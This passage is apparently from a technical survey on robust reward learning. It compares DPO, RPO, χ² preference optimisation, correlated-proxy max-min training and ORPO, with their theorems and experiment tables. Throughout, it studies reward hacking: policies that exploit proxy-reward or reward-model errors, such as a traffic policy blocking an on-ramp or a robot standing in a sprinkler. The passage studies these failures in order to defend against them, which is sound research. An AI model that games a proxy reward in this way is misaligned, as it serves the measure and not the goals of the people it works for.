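In the earlier example, responses a, b and c are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison is one in which a beat b. The DPO loss is log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^τ ), which is minimised when π(b) = 0, for any positive π(a). The policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) therefore fits the data as well as (1, 0, 0). Since the reference policy produces response a 4.5 times as often as c, choosing (0.5, 0, 0.5) amounts to rating c above a by τ log 4.5, though the data contain no evidence about c. RPO adds −ητ log π(a), which is lowest when π(a) = 1, so its solution always produces response a and has an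 expected reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for (0.5, 0, 0.5).

Minimising the plain loss can lead to the bad policy but does not have to. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's alone, and c's probability would shrink. But in a neural network the responses share parameters, so a step that raises a's score may also raise c's.

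How well imitation works also depends on how good the winning response is. If the only comparison had been between b and c, and b had won, RPO would always give b and earn 0.5, less than the reference policy's 0.675.

### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that if r̂ solves the min-max problem, its best response π_r̂ also solves the original max-min problem. This holds because the KL penalty gives each reward only one best response.

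The reward class has to be compact so that a worst reward exists. Networks with bounded weights meet this condition, but the example with a, b and c does not. In that example, the loss keeps falling as the gap between a and b grows, so the solution given above is a limit that training approaches but never reaches.

The class also has to be convex-like, the condition in Fan's theorem that lets the order of the maximum and minimum be swapped. Any convex class qualifies, because L(r) is convex in the reward. By step 4, if two rewards have best responses π₁ and π₂, their average has a best response proportional to √(π₁π₂). If language models represent the rewards, a convex class must therefore contain, for any two of its models, a third whose probability for every whole response is the normalised geometric mean of theirs. Models with one fixed architecture generally do not form such a class.

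The closed form and the uniqueness both come from the KL penalty. But the guarantee below sets the penalty's strength to τ = 1/√n, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons. With a penalty this weak, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two responses' rewards changes the odds between them by a factor of about 12. The theorem applies to an exact minimiser, which training does not find.

### An example where the order matters

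The convexity condition was already known in 2024 to fail for networks. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, showed that the guarantee can fail when the condition does. Their example has one prompt and four responses. A safe response is worth 1/2, and the reference policy gives it with probability 1/2. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless response has the remaining probability. The reward class contains two functions, which differ only in which rare response is worth 1 and which is worth 0.

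With n = 100, there is about a 13 per cent chance that no comparison includes either long shot. Both rewards then fit the data equally well and the imitation term cannot separate them, so RPO may select the wrong one. The table shows the results in this case for τ = 0.1, with the last row for χ² preference optimisation, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Policy | Safe response | Worthless long shot | Expected true reward |
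|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| Exact max-min policy | 97% | 1% | 0.50 |
| RPO, wrong reward | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χ² preference optimisation, wrong reward | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

The max-min policy has to do well under both rewards, so it mostly gives the safe response. RPO optimises for only one of them. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, which gives 1/2 to each long shot, the min-max problem would select that average and RPO would match the max-min policy.

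The example relies on an unlucky tie-break. If RPO chose between the two rewards by coin flip, it would earn 0.80 when the choice was right and 0.20 when it was wrong. Its mean of 0.50 would be no worse than the max-min policy's, but RPO would be taking a gamble that the max-min policy avoids. Tuning τ does not restore the guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a version with two prompts, with probability at least 6 per cent the shortfall is at least 1/16 for small τ and at least of order 1/log n for large τ. Real networks can represent far more than two rewards, so these results show a gap in the theory but do not measure how often RPO fails.

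The same objection applies to two other methods from 2024 that Huang and colleagues group with RPO. Value-incentivised preference optimisation, by Cen and others, has its own guarantee for linear rewards, which form a convex class. Reward-model distillation, by Fisch and others, trains the policy to reproduce the reward differences of a separate reward model. If the learner can instead keep collecting comparisons, reversing the sign of the imitation term makes it explore, and Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Xie and others that this works without convexity.

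### The guarantee and its constants

For the max-min policy, Liu and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward from any comparison policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n).

Rewards lie between 0 and R, and ι is the square root of log(N/δ), where N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over rewards in the class, of the amount by which a reward underrates π relative to the baseline, divided by that reward's root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data.

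1. The true reward is one of the adversary's options, so the learned policy's worst-case score cannot be much higher than its true score.
2. The learned policy has the best worst-case score. Its shortfall from π is therefore at most the amount by which some reward r underrates π, minus 1/η times the extra loss that r incurs on the comparisons, plus τ times π's KL divergence.
3. A reward whose differences are off by Δ on the data's pairs has a loss higher by at least 2κ²Δ², apart from sampling error. Here κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences.
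4. By the definition of C, such a reward can underrate π by at most CΔ. The quantity CΔ − 2κ²Δ²/η is never more than C²η/(8κ²), and choosing η in proportion to 1/√n gives the stated rate.

As in Zhan and colleagues' theorem, the data need to cover only π and the baseline. If π and the baseline each always give one response, and 1 per cent of the pairs in the data compare those two responses, C can be as large as 10. The bound depends on C² because η does not depend on C. A better-tuned η would make the bound grow with C rather than C², but nobody knows C in advance.

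The factor (1 + e^R)² is 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. It is this large partly because the proof uses a loose bound on the slope of σ. The exact slope gives the same constant as in the linear case, about 150 for R = 5. This constant still grows exponentially with R, which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

The size of the class is a bigger problem. Counting the possible settings of 7 billion 16-bit parameters gives ι ≈ 280,000. With R = 1, C = 1 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is about 19,000, although the shortfall can never exceed 1. The theorem shows which quantities matter but gives no useful bound for any particular language model. Li and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√n for n training prompts without relying on consistent reward estimates, and under a milder condition on the features. However, they assume linear rewards and treat the true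 rewards on those prompts as known, which removes the problem RPO is meant to solve.

The RPO paper also extends the guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in training. Liu and colleagues support their assumption about this ratio with plots of prompt embeddings reduced from 1,536 dimensions to two, but overlap in two dimensions is weak evidence that the ratio is small.

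### The 2024 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by training a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and a version of Gemma-7B on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the same settings as for DPO, apart from the imitation term. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model beats a version of GPT-4, with or without a correction for length.

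| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before preference training | 5.09 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Mistral, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma, before preference training | 7.27 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

RPO is ahead in all six comparisons with DPO, but the gain from adding the imitation term is small compared with the gain from preference training. In the Gemma series, the AlpacaEval scores are almost equal. In direct comparisons on held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO by 56 per cent to 44 in the Mistral series and by 54 to 46 in the Gemma series. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons. The researchers started with 200 prompts and discarded those with unusable verdicts, which left 150. The standard error of a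 win rate on 150 prompts is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie.

They also tracked the log-probability of the preferred responses, which fell steadily under DPO and much less under RPO. They took this as a sign of less over-optimisation, but the imitation term directly trains for a smaller drop, so it would probably have happened even if the answers had not improved. The paper also reports gains in mathematics, reasoning and coding. Unlike Gao and colleagues, who used a gold model, they did not compare the policy with a known true reward, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

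Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two slightly earlier methods added terms similar to their imitation loss, and present their own contribution as the explanation of why adding the loss helps. Huang and colleagues later gave a counterexample, so that explanation holds only for reward classes that are convex or close to it.

### Penalising large probability ratios

Huang and colleagues' own method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), drops the adversary and strengthens the penalty. A reward fitted to responses from the reference policy is accurate, on average, for responses that policy gives. For another policy π, the average error in reward differences is at most about √(C_χ) times as large, where

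C_χ(π) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

This number, C_χ, is 1 for the reference policy and 1/p for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability p. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, it equals the χ² divergence between the two policies. KL divergence is a poor substitute. Suppose a policy gives 1 per cent of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C_χ is about 101, so the learned reward could be ten times less accurate for this policy than for the reference.

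χPO therefore penalises both divergences with the same weight τ. The derivation follows steps 2, 4 and 5 again, and the only change to the DPO loss, apart from clipping very large differences, is that each log( π/π_ref ) becomes

π/π_ref + log( π/π_ref ).

The ratio is small for responses that have become less likely, so the loss behaves like DPO's. As a response becomes more likely, the ratio soon dominates, and a given reward produces a much smaller increase in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, about 22,000, while adding the χ² term lowers the limit to roughly 11. This is why χPO put only 3 per cent of its probability on the worthless long shot in the example, even though it fitted the same wrong reward as RPO.

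The change removes the need for a convex class. The shortfall from any policy π is of order

V · e^(2R) · √( C_χ(π) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V is the largest reward difference that the policies in it can imply. The class must contain the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty, which a large network might approximately do. The exponential constant remains. So does the tuning problem: the best τ depends on C_χ(π), and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data. A choice that ignores C_χ(π) gives a bound that grows with C_χ(π) instead of its square root.

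The experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise texts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. The table gives win rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Penalty weight τ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
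| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, τ = 0.05 and one pass over the data, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. χPO degrades much less when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the two at the same τ, since χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's and its policies stay closer to the reference. A developer who can tune τ and stop early gets about the same best result from either method. The experiments did not include RPO, so they do not show whether the theoretical difference between RPO and χPO matters in practice.

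*SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to handle preference labels that are private or partly corrupted. It uses χPO rather than DPO because a DPO guarantee needs data that cover every policy in the class, while χPO's guarantee needs data that cover only the policy χPO is compared with.

This advantage depends on people's preferences coming from a reward function. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward fits. A natural goal in that case is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy are not enough for any algorithm to find one, even when the algorithm only has to distinguish two possible patterns of preference. Their iterative version of χPO trains the policy against earlier copies of itself. It works when, for any policy, the data cover some policy that does nearly as well against the learned policy.

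### Keeping the original order of play

Repeated play also avoids the need for convexity, by solving the max-min problem directly. Self-play with an adversarial critic, which Ji and others proposed in 2024, has a guarantee that depends on coverage of a single policy. According to Huang and colleagues, reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, each of which solves a problem like DPO's. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 training runs. The method also assumes that for every policy in the class there is another whose log-ratio with it reproduces the reward, which is an unusual assumption about a set of networks.

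The 2026 algorithm by Ren and Xie handles tasks with many steps. In each round it searches for a reward function and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. It seeks the pair that makes the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour in the data, subject to a penalty that keeps both functions close to the trajectory labels and consistent with each other. The algorithm then multiplies the policy's probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. After K rounds it returns an even mixture of the K policies. Averaging over rounds replaces the change of order used in RPO, so the reward class need not be convex.

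Repeated play takes a lot of computation here too. The optimisation error shrinks only as 1/√K, and the stated guarantee needs at least as many rounds as there are trajectories, each with a new search over rewards and value functions. The class of value functions must also contain, at least approximately, the result of every one-step update under every candidate reward. RPO fits only once, so it avoids both the repeated searches and this requirement on the value functions.

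For tasks where each trajectory gets a single numerical score, Ren and Xie prove that the data requirement cannot be reduced much. With H steps and n trajectories, every algorithm has a shortfall of at least order H²/√n on some task, even if the environment is deterministic and the data cover the best policy well. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes 16 times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. If the goal is for every step to succeed and the label records only whether they all did, the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^H, or about a million for 20 steps.

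## Solving for the worst reward in closed form

Algorithms in which the policy moves first, like Ren and Xie's, search for a new worst-case reward in every round. For some reward sets, a formula gives the worst-case reward for any policy, so no search is needed. Substituting the formula leaves a single maximisation over policies, without changing the order of play. The ellipsoid of linear rewards and the ball used for regret were two such sets. This section covers another, which assumes only that the true reward correlates with a proxy.

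### Robustness as a concave utility

For a fixed reward set R, let

g(μ) = min over r in R of ⟨μ, r⟩.

Each reward gives a linear function of μ, so g, the minimum of these functions, is concave. Robust reward learning therefore amounts to maximising a concave function over the achievable occupancy measures, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which that function is linear. In the example with two responses and two opposite rewards, g is the smaller of the two response probabilities, so it peaks at 1/2 for the even mixture.

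Researchers call this broader problem reinforcement learning with general utility. It also includes exploration, where the aim is to visit states as evenly as possible. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose the utility function, and shows that reward robustness is the special case in which the utility is linear in both μ and the adversary's choice. Constrained reinforcement learning is another special case, in which the adversary sets the penalty for breaking each constraint.

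If the current policy has only one worst-case reward r*, then r* is the gradient of g at μ. A small policy step that raises the return under r* therefore raises g too. The learner can estimate the policy's occupancy measure, compute r*, take one step of ordinary reinforcement learning on r*, then repeat. The steps have to be small, because a policy fully optimised for r* may do badly under the next worst-case reward.

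When r* has no formula, Liu, Wu and colleagues take several gradient steps for the adversary and then one for the policy. Their policy minimises the objective and their adversary maximises it. They prove that this method approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds if the adversary's objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount. A plain reward set doesn't provide this curvature. In the two-response example, g has a kink at the best policy, where r* jumps from one reward to the other. A quadratic penalty on the adversary, like the one Junca and Leiva use, would supply the curvature. A stationary point may also fall short of the maximum, because g is concave in μ but not in the parameters of a policy network.

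### A soft minimum over uncertain rewards

The pessimistic score for ensembles, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], is another exact solution for the adversary, and the proof is short. Let p be the learner's beliefs about the reward of one response, and let Q be the distribution that the adversary puts in its place, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). Write Z for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z. Then for every Q,

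E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The last term is zero only if Q = Q*, so the adversary's best score is −β log Z. This score cannot exceed the mean of p, because the adversary can leave p unchanged without a penalty.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. With β = 0.5, the adversary raises the combined weight of those two from 20 to 65 per cent, and the score is 0.59 instead of the mean of 0.80. The Gaussian shortcut gives 0.64, so it can overestimate the score as well as underestimate it.

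Hahami and colleagues also derive the mirror-image formula β log E[exp(r/β)] from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty counts in a response's favour. It would give this response a score of 0.91. The ensemble's scores are the same in both cases, so choosing the formula with the lower score is a decision to guard against reward hacking. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty. This avoids tuning a second parameter, but it means that loosening the penalty also strengthens the adversary. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

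Like taking the minimum for each response separately, the formula can remove the training signal. In the example with two opposite rewards, both responses score 0.14 at β = 0.2. A better-matched adversary would reweight whole reward models. The policy's score would be −β log E[exp(−J(π, r_k)/β)], where the expectation is over the models k. A policy that always gives the same response would still score 0.14, but one that mixes the two responses evenly would score 0.50.

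### Penalties as hidden adversaries

The link also runs the other way. A continuous concave function is the lower edge of a family of linear functions, so a convex penalty on a policy's behaviour implies an adversary, whether or not the developer had one in mind. For the KL penalty,

J(π, r) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over π′ of J(π, r − τ log(π′/π_ref)),

where the KL divergence is averaged over the states that π visits. The adversary guesses a policy π′ and lowers the reward of actions that π′ takes more often than the reference policy does. Its most damaging guess is π itself. Since no probability exceeds 1, it can lower the reward of an action with reference probability q by at most τ log(1/q). With τ = 0.05, that is 0.69 for a one-in-a-million response. The penalty therefore protects against a reward model that overrates such a response by 0.69, but not by 5.

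Eysenbach and Levine prove a similar result for an entropy bonus in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. A policy's return plus its entropy equals its worst-case return over a set of rewards that are not much lower than the original. Their set depends on the policy, so the adversary can choose where to lower the reward based on the states the policy visits. The set in the formula above is fixed in advance, so the KL-penalised problem is an ordinary max-min problem.

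In one of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, a robot trained with an entropy bonus learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal, and often got past an obstacle that the researchers added later. A robot trained without the bonus almost always hit the obstacle. They stress that this robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient. The coefficient also determines the implied reward set, so a developer who tunes it for stable training is choosing a reward set without considering evidence about the reward.

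### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for familiar behaviour. When people drive, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* defines a proxy as a reward that has a correlation of ρ > 0 with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other pairs. In a simulated motorway merge, a policy trained for average speed blocked the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

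Liu, Sun and Zheng take every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy as the reward set and solve for the worst one. Let p now be the proxy and R the true reward, both shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Shifting and scaling R does not change how it ranks policies. The derivation treats each reward as a vector whose squared length is the average of the reward's square under the reference policy.

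1. Split the true reward into R = ρp + √(1 − ρ²) · u. The part u has mean 0 and length 1 and is uncorrelated with p, so it is at right angles to the proxy.
2. Let L = μ/μ_ref, the ratio of the two policies' visits to each state-action pair. The return of π is the reference policy's average of L · R. The average of L² is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures.
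3. Split L into 1 + E_π[p] · p + w, with w at right angles to both the constant and p. By Pythagoras' theorem, w has length √(χ² − E_π[p]²).
4. The return is then ρE_π[p] plus √(1 − ρ²) times the inner product of w and u. The adversary controls only the direction of u, and does most damage by pointing it opposite to w.

The worst-case return is

ρE_π[p] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[p]²).

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that must carry over to the true reward. The second penalises changes in behaviour that the proxy does not account for. The reference policy scores zero, so any policy with a positive score is guaranteed to improve on it.

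Fixing the variance makes the reward set a sphere, which is not convex. Filling in the sphere gives a ball, which is convex, and doesn't change any policy's worst case, because a linear function over a ball always reaches its minimum on the surface. The added rewards have the same covariance with the proxy but less variance, so their correlation with it is greater than ρ. The return is linear and the set of occupancy measures is compact, so Sion's theorem applies to the ball, and max-min and min-max have the same value.

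Suppose there are four actions, the reference policy chooses among them evenly, the proxy is (1, 1, −1, −1) and ρ = 0.6.

| Policy | Expected proxy | χ² | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.53 |
| Actions 1 and 2, half the time each | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The proxy rates the last two policies equally. If the policy always takes action 1, the adversary chooses the reward (−0.53, 1.73, −0.60, −0.60), which has the required mean, variance and correlation. The correlation is evidence that actions 1 and 2 are good on average, but not that either one is good by itself. A policy that splits evenly between them earns 0.60 under every reward in the set.

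The score has no lower limit if a policy visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, because a correlation measured on other pairs does not constrain the reward there. For pairs that the reference policy rarely visits, the limit is loose. With ρ = 0.6, the reward for a pair with reference probability one in a million can be about 800 standard deviations below the value predicted from the proxy.

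### Comparison with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization

*Correlated Proxies* had already proposed a penalty for the same problem. Its algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

E_π[p] − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

Dividing this by ρ gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound is valid but loose, because ORPO penalises all of χ², including the part that comes from following the proxy. For the even split between actions 1 and 2, the bound is 0.33, while the exact worst case is 0.60.

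For any policy that raises the proxy, ORPO's objective is positive exactly when the max-min score is positive, which can be shown by squaring both terms of ORPO's objective. Both methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements on the reference and differ only in how they rank them. For example, with ρ = 0.6, compare a policy with an expected proxy of 1 and w = 0 to one with an expected proxy of 2 and a w of length 0.8. The first policy has the higher max-min score (0.60 versus 0.56), but the second has the higher ORPO score (0.28 versus 0.20).

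*Correlated Proxies* argues for ORPO mainly on the grounds that penalties on action probabilities can miss large changes in outcomes. In one of its environments, a controller gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy counts the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a bound on the true reward. For a language model that answers a prompt in one step, ORPO's penalty is the same as a penalty on action probabilities.

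The experiments covered five environments:

- **Traffic:** autonomous cars merge onto a motorway. The proxy replaces commute time with speed.
- **Pandemic:** a policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the insulin controller just described, with health risk as the true reward.
- **Tomato:** a robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.
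- **Language model:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one supplies the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy (ORPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
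| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Unpenalised training did much worse than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising occupancy helped most in Glucose and Tomato, where small changes in action lead to very different states. The language-model row compares only KL with χ², and the difference is small.

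### Estimating the density ratio

In large environments, L can't be computed directly, so both methods train a classifier to distinguish the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's, using the same loss as generative adversarial imitation learning. The classifier's output d(s, a) is the log-odds that a pair came from the trained policy. The ideal output is log L, so e^d estimates L, and the average of e^d − 1 over the trained policy's data estimates χ². The estimate of L also gives the worst-case reward for each pair, and an ordinary reinforcement learning step then updates the policy using that reward. The classifier is unnecessary for language models because both policies' response probabilities are available.

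Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO code barely trained this classifier. In Traffic, its loss stayed near 2 log 2 ≈ 1.4, the loss of a classifier that outputs zero everywhere and so estimates that the two policies behave identically. Taking many more gradient steps per round brought the loss below 0.2, which means the classifier separates the two policies almost perfectly. Either their behaviour hardly overlaps or the classifier has partly memorised its samples, and memorising would inflate χ².

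The extra steps raised training time from 5 hours to 10 in Traffic and from 7 to 37 in Glucose. When the researchers gave ORPO the same schedule, it visited pairs that the reference policy never visited about half as often in Traffic. ORPO's true reward improved in Pandemic and Glucose but fell in Traffic and Tomato. Liu, Sun and Zheng also prove that the average error in L shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that the ratio stays between fixed limits, which excludes the unvisited pairs that matter most.

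### What max-min training achieved

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies in the same five environments, with ρ set to 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose and 0.4 for the other two. The table below shows the policies' true rewards. The Traffic rewards are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, classifier trained longer | Max-min |
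|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not needed | 16.32 |

The max-min policy beat the reference policy everywhere, but original ORPO had a higher true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model task. Part of ORPO's lead may come from tuning, since its developers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, while Liu, Sun and Zheng chose ρ without it. In the language-model task, they also tried averaging an ensemble of five small reward models, but this reached only 16.12.

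The next table shows the estimated worst-case returns, in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. The estimates leave out pairs that the reference policy never visited.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, classifier trained longer | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
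| Language model | −1.84 | not needed | −0.10 |

Max-min training improved on original ORPO in every environment. Some of the gain came from the better classifier, which by itself closed 73 per cent of the gap in Glucose and 32 per cent in Traffic. In Tomato, ORPO with the longer schedule had the best score, but it visited unseen pairs about three times as often as the max-min policy. With those pairs included, the max-min policy scores higher only if their reward could be below about −13,500 standard deviations.

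All the max-min scores are negative, while the reference policy scores zero. Training therefore did not solve the max-min problem, because keeping the reference policy would have given a better worst case. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from that policy. Poor optimisation or an inflated estimate of χ² could explain this, and an inflated estimate would also distort the comparison with ORPO. The language-model result is the most reliable because it does not depend on a classifier. In that experiment, max-min training lowered the true reward somewhat and made the worst case much better, but still did not guarantee an improvement over the reference policy.

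### Using known features

A general reward set lets the adversary choose rewards that no designer would consider plausible. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore also tried restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights, still with correlation ρ. For a given policy, the adversary solves a small quadratic problem over the weights. The solver first transforms the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, which makes each weight easy to compute.

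Under the sign constraint, fixing the reward's variance can give a different answer from only capping it. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have mean 0 and variance 1, the proxy is the first feature and ρ = 0.6. The weights must then be exactly 0.6 and 0.8, so the adversary has no choice. If the reward's variance could be smaller, the adversary could reduce the second weight to zero and ignore any gain on that feature. The solver also applies the sign constraint after transforming the features. Each transformed feature may mix several original ones, so the constraint may no longer match what the designer knows.

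The researchers trained this version only in Traffic and Pandemic, where suitable features were available. The table gives worst-case returns over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then over weighted sums of the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training.

| Environment and features | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
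| Traffic, true reward's features | −0.83 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic, true reward's features | −2.65 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

Only the two positive scores in these experiments indicate a guaranteed improvement, and both depend on having the right features. The linear version also did well on the true reward. It scored −675 in Traffic, close to ORPO's −666, and its −9.9 in Pandemic was the best of any method. The adversary's weights can also help a designer find weaknesses in a proxy. Against the general max-min policy in Traffic, nearly all the weight was on the distance between cars.

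In a broader test, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlations and averaged the policies' returns. The max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over much of the range of correlations in both environments. This is better evidence of robustness than the worst-case scores, because it does not rely on the formula used to train the policy.

### Choosing the correlation

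The method needs a value for ρ, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose among them mainly by worst-case return. These returns are not directly comparable across values of ρ, because a larger ρ improves the worst-case return of any policy that raises the proxy reward, even if its behaviour stays the same. The rule therefore favours trusting the proxy. In Glucose, it led them to choose 0.9, which gave a true reward of −48,200, while 0.8 would have given −33,300.

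| Environment | Values of ρ at which max-min beat the reference policy on true reward |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.2 to 0.6 |

That is 13 of 36 runs, compared with 15 of 36 for ORPO at matching penalty strengths. Those strengths, however, covered only a narrow part of the range a developer would normally search.

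A developer cannot simply choose a low ρ to be cautious. At ρ = 0.1, the true reward was −1,428 in Traffic and −169,300 in Glucose, far below the reference policy in both. In theory, a ρ that is too low should be safe, because the exact solution scores at least zero and a true reward with a higher correlation can only improve on that. Unless the actual correlations were below 0.1, these failures must come from the training or the estimates and not from the reward set.

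Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating ρ from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards. If 100 independent pairs gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.71, and the developer could use the lower end. Consecutive steps of one trajectory are not independent, so the sample would have to come from many trajectories. The true rewards also have to be numerical scores, which pairwise comparisons do not supply. Liu, Sun and Zheng also propose minimising the worst-case regret over ρ, but they have not tested this.

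## Retraining the reward model on what the policy exploits

The methods so far treat the preference data as fixed and make the policy cautious where those data leave the reward uncertain. A developer who can still buy labels can instead find where the reward model is wrong and correct it there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes this as a game with the roles reversed, in which the learner chooses the model and the policy is the adversary.

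Let r_true be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and A(π, r) = J(π, r) − J(π_base, r) the advantage over a baseline, which cancels the constants that comparisons leave open. The two problems are

- max over π, min over r in R, of A(π, r),
- min over r̂, max over π, of | A(π, r_true) − A(π, r̂) |.

| | Max-min problem | Error-minimising game |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of training | A cautious policy | A reward that is accurate where policies go |
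| Adversary's choice | The least favourable plausible reward | The policy that r̂ misjudges most |
| Data | Fixed | New labels on the adversary's responses |
| Untested responses | The policy avoids them | The developer pays to have them judged |

If the reward is accurate enough, the policy no longer has to be cautious. Suppose the worst error over all policies is ε, and let π* and π̂ be the best policies for r_true and r̂. Then

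A(π*, r_true) ≤ A(π*, r̂) + ε ≤ A(π̂, r̂) + ε ≤ A(π̂, r_true) + 2ε.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on r̂ therefore comes within 2ε of the best possible policy. The argument assumes that r̂ is accurate for both π̂ and π*.

### What the theory proves for simulators

Dann and colleagues developed the game for learned simulators, which predict how an environment will respond to each action. A policy trained in a simulator can exploit errors in the simulated physics, much as a language model exploits errors in a reward model. They look for the simulator that minimises the largest gap between simulated and real return across policies.

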